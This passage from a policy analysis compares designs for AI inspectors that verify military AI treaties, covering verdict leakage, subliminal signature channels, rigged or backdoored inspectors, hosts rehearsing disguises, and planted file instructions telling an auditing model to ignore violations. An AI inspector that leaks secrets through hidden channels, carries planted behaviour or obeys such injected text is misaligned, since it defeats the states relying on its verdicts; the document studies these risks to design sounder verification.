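| The number of violations each year | 7.7 bits |
| Whether there was any violation | 1 bit |

A yearly count protects State A well but is of little use to State B. State B would not know which data centre to ask about, and it might hear about a January violation in December. State A could not rebut an accusation without knowing which workload it concerned. The count would also be hard to interpret. At the error rates assumed earlier, a single inspector would report about 10 violations if there were none and about 12 if there were two. Chance would often move the count by three in either direction, so State B could infer almost nothing from a report of 12.

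The limits apply only if nothing but the verdict gets out. If an inspector can also crash, the crash acts as a fourth possible answer and raises the yearly limit from 317 bits to 400. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly finds that overseers should count information revealed through aborted runs, and that even accurate transcripts can add up to substantial disclosure. Timing can reveal more still. If a verdict can come out at any second within an hour, the choice of second can carry 11.8 bits, more than seven times as much as the verdict. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes, but he did not build this into his prototype.

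What an audit reveals also depends on who chooses the questions. Rowstron's auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", but the side that wants the audit writes the questions, and it could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1. He therefore limits each session to about 40 questions, or about 80 bits of answers. That is too little for a 256-bit key, but four sessions would be enough, so a treaty would need a limit across all sessions. Fixing the question in the treaty would be safer still.

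Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. When he paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system correctly answered every time that the code did not match. But 18 answers to more subjective questions about the code also changed, although the code was the same. He advises users to read the longer explanation that a second AI assembles from many short answers. A host would count each of those answers as further disclosure. The tests provide little evidence about whether the seal would hold, because he emulated the sealed hardware and sent the material to a remote Gemini model.

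### The channel that Simmons found

A signature that proves a verdict is genuine can carry information beyond the verdict itself. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, discovered this problem in the 1970s while working on equipment to monitor treaties.

One project concerned seismic sensors that the United States might place on Soviet territory to detect nuclear tests. The United States had to know that nobody had altered the data in transit, but if the sensor encrypted everything, the Soviet Union, as host, could not tell whether it was sending anything besides ground movements. An early compromise was to send the data unencrypted, followed by a short encrypted check value. The host could read the data immediately, and the United States would later hand over old keys so that the host could examine the check values too. Public-key cryptography then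 offered a neater solution, in which the sensor signs each message with a private key and the host uses a public key to check the signature immediately but cannot forge one.

In 1978 the US government was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would need signatures that the Americans could not forge. Simmons showed that such signatures could hide a message, in what he called a subliminal channel. Some methods allow many valid signatures for the same text, so the signer can convey information by choosing among them. If there are 1,024 valid signatures, the choice carries 10 bits, enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The Americans could confirm that the signature was valid without detecting the message.

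An AI inspector's verdicts need signatures for the same reason. The original version of the Digital Signature Algorithm, a US government standard, uses a secret 160-bit number in each signature, and anyone with the signing key can recover that number. If a rigged inspector chose those numbers, 200 signed verdicts could carry 32,000 hidden bits, about 100 times as much information as the verdicts themselves. The states can close this channel by using a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each verdict.

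AI models make it easier to hide a message in an output, because a cheat could pass off the resulting changes as ordinary rounding differences between runs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes reporting the extra details needed to reproduce an output exactly, so that any difference counts as a failure.

An inspector could also leak information through physical channels. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that removes messages hidden in timing, analogue signals and packet headers. It uses passive splitters on optical fibres, and coin-flipping protocols where it needs random numbers, so neither state has to trust the other's processor. The gateway is meant to stop a host from secretly exporting the results of undeclared work, but the states could put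 a similar one around an inspector. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built it, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### What researchers have measured

Fixed verdicts avoid the leaks that can occur when AI models write freely. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models given a secret word wrote short stories, and leakage reached 79% on the paper's measure. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while models with at least 12 billion reached 83 to 84% in two model families. Short jokes leaked almost nothing. A state that wants an explanation with every verdict is therefore asking for riskier output, and a more capable inspector may increase the risk. In *SNEAK* (2026), a test of selective information sharing, models leaked substantially more than people did.

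An inspector may leak a secret even if it words its output carefully, because other features of the output may depend on the secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that an adversary who combines several such features can reconstruct large secret numbers, even from a model that refuses to state them. The features that reveal the secret differ between models, so the researchers trained their detector on each model they audited. State A would need similar access to State B's inspector to do the same, and State B would have reason to refuse.

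A monitor that sees only the outputs cannot tell how much they leak. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) finds that even the exact distribution of a sender's messages is not enough to determine this. The monitor also has to know which secret lay behind each message. State A knows its own secrets and could check for leaks this way, but a neutral body could do so only if State A shared those secrets.

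Tests can also prove that an inspector leaks, but not that it is safe. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding one prompt that causes a leak from providing a guarantee that covers every prompt in a declared range. A host that certifies an inspector needs the guarantee, because a planted leak could depend on a trigger that no test contains.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would ideally remove the conflict between inspection and secrecy. They work best for statements that a computer can check by itself. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers checks that need outside evidence, such as a physician's judgement, and notes that researchers have proved limits on how efficiently anyone can verify them, even when nothing has to be kept private. Checking whether an officer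 with ten seconds to object really makes the decision would probably need outside evidence too.

The work closest to treaty verification is a study of minimal disclosure that Daley cited in August 2026. It measured leakage in six bounded verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. Daley treats the study as a method, not as proof that a monitoring system would withstand a hostile state. He wants what he calls filterability, meaning that monitors can separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and the host can check what they collected, kept and disclosed. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal for commercial AI, in which users could inspect each disclosure of their data. A host could easily inspect 200 one-word verdicts, but 200 written reports would be harder because a person can read a sentence without noticing what it reveals.

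### When the host can read the inspector

Certification can expose the inspector's secrets to the host. To certify an inspector by examining it, State A needs its code and weights, but these also let State A test disguises against the inspector in private. If each disguise independently had a 5% chance of passing, State A would have a better than even chance of finding one that works in 14 attempts, and a 95% chance in 59.

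State A could also put instructions in its files telling a language model to ignore what it finds. Rowstron concludes that nobody can block this completely, because the auditor has to read the files as they are. His system makes the host commit to every file in advance and sign a record of the session, so a successful trick leaves evidence. That might deter a company that could end up in court, but it is less likely to deter a state, because the host keeps the files and the only readable copy of the log.

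A host can still learn from real verdicts if the inspector is kept closed, though more slowly. Suppose the inspector's verdict depends on how long an officer has to object. State A could submit workloads with different delays, halving the remaining range each time. Ten verdicts would locate the limit to within about a thousandth of the original range. Some verdicts would be "violation", but State A could call those cases honest misunderstandings of a vague rule.

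The joint design gives the host the most help with both certification and practice, since each state has the whole inspector. The two states are at least in an equal position if they have similar computing power. They could retrain the inspector often to make practice less useful, but both would have to approve each new version and would then have a copy of it.

A neutral body can make it much harder for states to practise deceiving its inspector by keeping the final version secret, but then neither state can certify the model by examining it. With paired inspectors, State A can practise freely against its own inspector, but this helps it deceive State B's inspector only to the extent that the two make the same mistakes. State B would want to keep its inspector closed, so State A would have to give an AI it cannot examine access to its military files.

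State A could accept such a machine if it could certify the container instead of the contents. It would need to be sure that only the verdict could leave, at a fixed time and in a fixed format, and that the machine's memory would never leave the building intact. The inspector could then contain almost anything and still reveal at most 1.58 bits per workload.

### Open infrastructure and secret tests

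Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification. Under this practice, State A could examine the shared data centre's building, its chips and the software that controls what goes in and out, while State B kept its tests secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons for the secrecy. A host that knows the tests can "teach to the test", producing work that passes but defeats the purpose of the rule. The tests may also contain secrets, since a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may require such knowledge.

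The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated that organisations can inspect code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them. They used technology that lets chips compute on data without exposing it. Harack thinks such technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but says it might be "foolhardy" to rely on current versions against the United States or China. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence for the procedure than for the hardware that rivals would need.

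The proposal also leaves open whether an AI inspector counts as infrastructure or as a test. Harack argues that people can inspect code down to the byte and prove it correct, which they can't do with a human inspector. But they can't do this with a large model's weights either. If the states open the model, the host can practise on it, and only the test cases remain secret. If they keep it closed, the host has to rely on the container.

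Secret tests would still make practice much less useful. Suppose State B has 1,000 tests and the data centre picks 50 at random for each workload. If a disguised violation would fail 20 of the 1,000, the chance that at least one of those 20 is picked is about 65%. If State A learned half the tests and reworked its disguise until it would fail only ten, the chance would fall to about 40%. If it learned all of them, it could rework the disguise until it passed every test. State B would therefore have to replace tests regularly, especially after a leak.

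State A also has reason to distrust secret tests, because one could check whether a model recognises a certain radar and return "undetermined" if it does. The container would limit how many bits such a test could send, but State B could still choose what those bits mean. State A could ask to open 50 tests out of every 100, chosen at random after State B has committed to all of them. If ten of the 100 were spying questions, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be below one in 1,000. A single spying question would have an even chance of staying hidden, and it could return an answer about every workload. The opened tests would also be useless for later inspections.

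In a joint build, secret tests conflict with the rule against black boxes, so the states would have to make an exception for each other's tests. A neutral body could write the tests and keep them from both rivals, but that would make the body a more valuable target for their spies. Secret tests fit most easily with paired inspectors, because each state already has a reason to keep its own methods secret.

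State B could also disclose old tests once it had stopped using them, much as the early seismic scheme would have released old keys. State A could then check whether the tests had covered only the banned workloads. If State B had used a test to learn a secret, State A would find out too late to recover it, but the prospect of exposure might discourage State B from trying. State B could never disclose some tests, because they would reveal an intelligence source or help someone build a weapon. State A would have to decide how many of those it could accept.

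## Combining the designs and choosing among them

Argentina and Brazil already combine all three designs to check each other's nuclear material. They run a joint agency, the only one of its kind between two countries, and each country's experts inspect the other's sites for it. The IAEA, which belongs to neither country, inspects the same sites and draws its own conclusions.

### How Argentina and Brazil check each other

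Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in July 1991, when they agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Two commissioners from each country oversee it, and an Argentine and a Brazilian take turns running its secretariat. Most of its inspectors work for nuclear organizations in their own countries and join ABACC for individual missions. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites, where they check the host's declarations by counting items, measuring samples, and examining seals and camera recordings.

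ABACC's inspectors don't inspect their own countries, so the agency never needs two national verdicts to match. The AI equivalent would be to let only State B's inspector judge State A's workloads. This would avoid mismatches, but nothing would correct State B's inspector if it was biased.

In the nuclear case, the IAEA provides the second opinion under an agreement, in force since 1994, with both countries and ABACC. The two agencies coordinate their visits, often inspect together, and share cameras, seals and measuring instruments. Their procedures are meant to let each agency reach an independent conclusion, although a fault in a shared camera could mislead both.

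Either agency can act without the other's agreement. If ABACC finds a problem, its commission informs the governments, and the country responsible has to correct it. After a serious breach, the other country may suspend or end the 1991 agreement. The IAEA's board can separately report a country to the UN Security Council. Neither agency could stop the other from reporting, so a disagreement between them would leave the governments with two conflicting reports.

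The best-known dispute was between the IAEA and a host country, Brazil, which had put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design. In 2004 the IAEA asked to see more. After months of talks, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and connections but not the centrifuges. The two sides settled the dispute before the plant began operating, when neither had to accuse the other of anything.

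Military AI rivals lack most of the conditions that made this possible for Argentina and Brazil. The two countries had begun nuclear cooperation years earlier, and their presidents had visited each other's sensitive plants in the late 1980s. Neither had nuclear weapons, and their nuclear programmes were at similar stages. They had also promised not to build any nuclear weapons, and a total ban is simpler to check than a limit on some uses of a technology that both armies keep using. Inspectors could measure uranium in kilograms, and the IAEA had decades of experience.

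The arrangement has barely been tested on military secrets. Its main test will be the fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine that Brazil is building. The 1994 agreement allows special procedures for such fuel, but Brazil began discussing them with the IAEA only in 2022. ABACC is good evidence that two inspectorates can share equipment and still report separately, but weaker evidence that inspections stop cheating, since neither country seems to have wanted a bomb after 1991.

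### Who would judge under the recent proposals

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained how compliance would be checked.

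Under Plan A, there would be no global regulator, and each country would regulate its own companies and let the others inspect its declared data centres. Those used for research would also publish live logs of their work for rival governments, companies and academics to read. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits, because a company could break the rules between visits or persuade a few auditors that dangerous work was harmless safety research.

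Under Plan A, if a Chinese regulator approved a project that Washington considered dangerous, the two governments would argue and perhaps threaten tariffs. As a last resort, each could destroy the other's newer data centres. Plan A therefore resembles paired national inspection, but it has no agreement rule for interpreting a disagreement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Inspectors initially have continuous physical access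 to the chips, and the treaty also supports each country's own verification efforts. *Article VII*, a treaty text on the related website If Anyone Builds It, gives the daily checks to an international agency, so the scheme combines a neutral body with national checks. The agency's secretariat chooses the methods, which may include cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work at the agency's own facility.

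A limit like this would also apply to an AI inspector unless the states exempted it. Training the hypothetical frontier model with 1 trillion parameters described earlier would use 120 times the limit. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, the largest legal model would have about 91 billion parameters. One thousand chips could train it in about a month, so both states could repeat the run.

Daley imagines a secretariat that the two rivals govern together. It would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and, if they did not match, request managed access, meaning a visit within agreed limits. In his example, states need only declare large training runs and let others monitor them, so the aim is early warning. The parties would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach, but Daley leaves open who should judge ambiguous evidence, a question he argues no cryptographic protocol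 can answer.

For an agreement among many countries, Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest a new organisation with three layers of verification: continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, on-site inspections, and the automatic inspection triggers described earlier. A program could then determine when inspectors visit a site, but people would still decide what they had found. They warn that this would take more judgement than some past inspections, because AI inspectors may have to decide whether a capability is dangerous, while chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present.

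These four proposals use machines to record, compare, rerun and raise alarms, but none gives an AI the final say. The inspector in the running example would have more authority. People could still review all its verdicts if both militaries let them read the files, because 400 workloads a year is fewer than eight a week. Reviewing every verdict would not work for the system Cankaya proposes, which would screen millions of workloads a day. Cankaya wants to automate most of the checking, but the states would still need a procedure for deciding whether an anomaly was an error or cheating.

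### The objection that "trustless" verification needs trust

Plan A is meant to work between governments that do not trust each other. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that its "trustless" verification would still require them to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and whoever settles disputes. He adds that monitoring can detect violations but cannot make a state want to comply. He would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and let a third party resolve disputes.

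Friedman is right about the list, but some items on it are harder to deal with than others. Rivals can compare machines from different makers and check declarations against chip sales, power use and intelligence. Technology helps much less with the rules of evidence, because somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough.

Even the declarations could omit a large amount of computing power. *additional research for plan a* discusses the project's estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal. The median estimate was equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of detection. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, that many chips could train the trillion-parameter model in a little over two days.

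Kokotajlo answers that a secret project with such a small share of the world's chips could not overtake the open ones, at least for a few years. This argument is reasonable for a race to superintelligence, but it helps less with a ban on certain military models, because a state could break the ban by secretly training one targeting model, without overtaking anyone. None of the inspectors compared here would see that model, since they read only declared workloads.

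Nobody at the project seems to have answered Friedman directly, but Kokotajlo concedes much of the point about judgement. His greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous, which he thinks is a problem for any plan to build superintelligence. He thinks open logs reduce the problem because rival companies have an incentive to point out what a regulator missed. Military files cannot be open like this, so a treaty on military AI would lose the safeguard he relies on most.

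### One suspected violation, handled five ways

Workload 137, the declared radar model whose code contains a routine that rewards early strikes, shows how the designs would differ. Suppose the routine ran but the logs do not show it, and rerunning the job would reveal that it had. Suppose also that an inspector needs one day to examine a workload, a rerun takes three more days, and a visit by human inspectors takes another ten. These times are invented and leave out political delays, which could be much longer.

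If a joint inspector catches the routine, both governments receive the verdict "violation" after one day, and State B learns nothing about the radar. State A can still withhold the files beforehand, or refuse to approve the inspector's next version in protest. But if the inspector passes the workload, whether because of an honest mistake, a tested disguise or planted behaviour, the case ends, and running the same inspector again would probably give the same answer.

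A neutral body could also give a verdict after one day. If it had doubts, it could order a rerun and a visit, and finish on day 14. Its staff might see the radar model while doing so. State A could refuse them entry, and a funder, a director or the company that supplied the AI model could influence the verdict without telling either government.

With paired inspectors, each state can rig its own inspector but not the other's, and the two verdicts differ. Under agree-to-accuse, the case ends on the first day with no violation declared, while under agree-to-clear, the model remains uncleared until a rerun or a visit settles the matter. If State A refuses both the rerun and the visit, the default outcome takes effect, on day 60 in the earlier example.

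The states could instead combine a joint inspector with national checks. The joint inspector would give the official verdict. Each state's own inspector would read the same evidence but could only demand a rerun. If the joint inspector passed workload 137, State B's inspector could demand a rerun, and by day 4 both states would know that the routine had run. To run the routine undetected, State A would have to fool both the joint inspector and State B's inspector, which State A did not build.

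One shared data centre could probably handle the extra work. With the error rates assumed earlier and a correlation of 0.5, State B's inspector would demand a rerun of about five workloads a year that the joint inspector had passed. State A would probably contest all of the roughly 12 accusations the joint inspector made against it. At three days each, these 17 reruns would take about 50 days, or 100 days for both states' workloads. A quota would stop either state from contesting everything, and would limit how much a rigged inspector could reveal through its choice of cases.

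The drawback is that State B's own machine would read all of State A's files, which a joint build was supposed to avoid. The states could reduce the exposure by letting national inspectors read only a random tenth of the workloads. Suppose State A uses behaviour planted in the joint inspector to get two violations a year past it, and State B's inspector catches 90% of the violations it reads. State B's inspector would then have about a 17% chance of catching at least one violation in the first year, and about a 61% chance within five years.

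Another combination keeps paired national inspectors and has a neutral inspector settle their disagreements. When the two verdicts match, the case ends after a day and the neutral body sees nothing. For workload 137, the neutral inspector would read the files on day 2 and could finish on day 5 after a rerun or day 15 after a visit. At the earlier estimate of about ten disputes a year, the neutral body would see only 5% of State A's workloads, though these would probably not be the least sensitive ones.

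As in a majority vote of three, whoever captured the tie-breaker would control every disputed case. Bias would also be hard to prove from 20 disputes a year between the two states. If the merits were evenly balanced, an unbiased tie-breaker would still side with State A in at least 14 of the 20 disputes in about 6% of years.

| Design | Who learns what about workload 137 | Who can block the process | Who could secretly control the result | Time to a verdict |
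|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inspector | Both governments get one verdict | State A, by withholding files | Either state, through behaviour planted during the build | 1 day, or 4 with a rerun |
| Neutral body | Its staff may see the files, and both governments get the verdict | State A, by refusing files or entry | A director, a funder or the model's supplier | 1 to 14 days |
| Paired inspectors | Both governments get two verdicts | State A can block an accusation under one rule, and State B a clearance under the other | Each state controls only its own inspector | 1 day if they match, otherwise up to 60 |
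| Joint inspector with national checks | Both governments get the joint verdict and learn of any demand for a rerun | State A, by withholding files or refusing a rerun | Either state, if its planted behaviour also gets past the rival's check | 1 day, or 4 with a rerun |
| Paired inspectors with a neutral tie-breaker | Both governments get all the verdicts, and neutral staff may see disputed files | State A, by refusing files or entry | Whoever controls the tie-breaker, in disputed cases | 1 day if they match, otherwise 2 to 15 |

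The table assumes that a rerun gives a clear answer. Cankaya points out that a match could also fail without cheating, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit or software misjudged an unusual case. Excusing every anomaly as a malfunction makes cheating safer, but the agreement soon collapses if states treat every anomaly as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants states to use tests to identify the typical false alarms, and to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. All five arrangements need such steps, but designing them is still an open problem.

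### Conditions that favour each design

Paired inspectors become cumbersome as more states join. If every state has to certify every other state's inspector, two states need two certifications and ten states need 90. A neutral body's inspector would need only ten. So would a joint inspector, but all ten states would have to approve each update. If each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, an update would pass about 90% of the time with two states and 60% with ten.

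Two rivals that start with paired inspectors may need a neutral body later, because other countries may have to join the agreement. Kokotajlo expects a deal between the United States and China to take in other countries within a year or two, partly because those countries control much of the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped development, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. An agreement on a narrow class of military models might stay bilateral for longer.

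Building an inspector jointly works best when the two states have similar AI capabilities, because each has to understand the other's work. If the gap is large, paired inspectors favour the more capable state. Suppose State A's inspector misses 10% of violations and State B's misses 34%, and each always passes its own side's workloads. Under agree-to-clear, where both inspectors must pass a workload, 34% of State A's violations would escape but only 10% of State B's. A neutral body could apply the same inspector to both states, although State B would gain little if that inspector came from State A.

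The leading state might not want any of these designs. Daley notes that a state that expects a lasting and decisive lead has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. Plan A tries to balance both countries' interests by giving China access to American research methods while preserving an American advantage in computing power. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington would be most likely to reject.

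The more secret the evidence, the stronger the case for a joint inspector that gives one-word verdicts inside a shared data centre. A neutral tie-breaker needs to see only the disputed files, while a neutral body that judges every case needs all the files. Paired inspectors are acceptable only if the host trusts the container around its rival's machine. But revealing very little may make an agreement harder to keep. Daley describes a cycle in which a host restricts access because it fears spying, the remaining doubt leads politicians on the other side to demand more access, and those demands make the host more afraid of spying.

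How quickly the states need a verdict depends partly on how many chips the host uses. A run of 10²⁴ calculations takes about a month on 1,000 chips, so even a 14-day inspection could finish before the run does if it began early. On 100,000 chips the same run takes about seven hours, so a one-day inspection would end too late to give warning unless the host needed clearance before starting the run. Hosts would accept a clearance requirement more readily if the inspector was fast and mismatches were rare, which favours a joint inspector.

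AI inspectors also have to be updated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, while the 1997 procedures for chemical weapons inspections still largely work. A neutral body whose director can approve updates would keep up more easily than a joint inspector whose updates need two governments' consent.

The choice between the two agreement rules depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Let a miss be M times as costly as a false alarm, and let Nᵥ and N꜀ be the numbers of violations and compliant workloads. If each inspector misses violations at rate p and wrongly flags compliant workloads at rate q, agree-to-clear has the lower total cost when

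M > N꜀q(1−q) / Nᵥp(1−p).

In the running example, the right-hand side is (198 × 0.05 × 0.95)/(2 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 52. The states should prefer agree-to-clear if a miss is more than 52 times as bad as a false alarm, and agree-to-accuse if it is less. The correlation between the inspectors drops out of the formula because it shrinks the advantages of both rules by the same proportion. If State A committed ten violations a year instead of two, the threshold would fall to about 10. The harm from errors with a single inspector, whether joint or neutral, is always halfway between the harm under the two rules, so the states would need another reason to use one, such as secrecy or speed.

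The calculation assumes that failing to clear a workload does as much harm as a false accusation. If it does only half as much harm, and the inspectors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls from 52 to about 12. The two governments would have to agree on how much harm each outcome does, and each would probably worry more about misses when it inspects and more about false alarms when it is the host. They could use agree-to-clear for the most dangerous kinds of workload and agree-to-accuse for the rest.

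Ordinary error rates matter less if the main purpose is to discourage cheating. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If State A would lose twice as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter it. Honest, independent inspectors each detect 90% of violations alone, and together they detect 81% under agree-to-accuse and 99% under agree-to-clear, so all three arrangements would deter State A. But if State A first finds a disguise that fools its own inspector, and the two inspectors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, State B's inspector has only a 45% chance of catching the violation, which is too low to deter State A.
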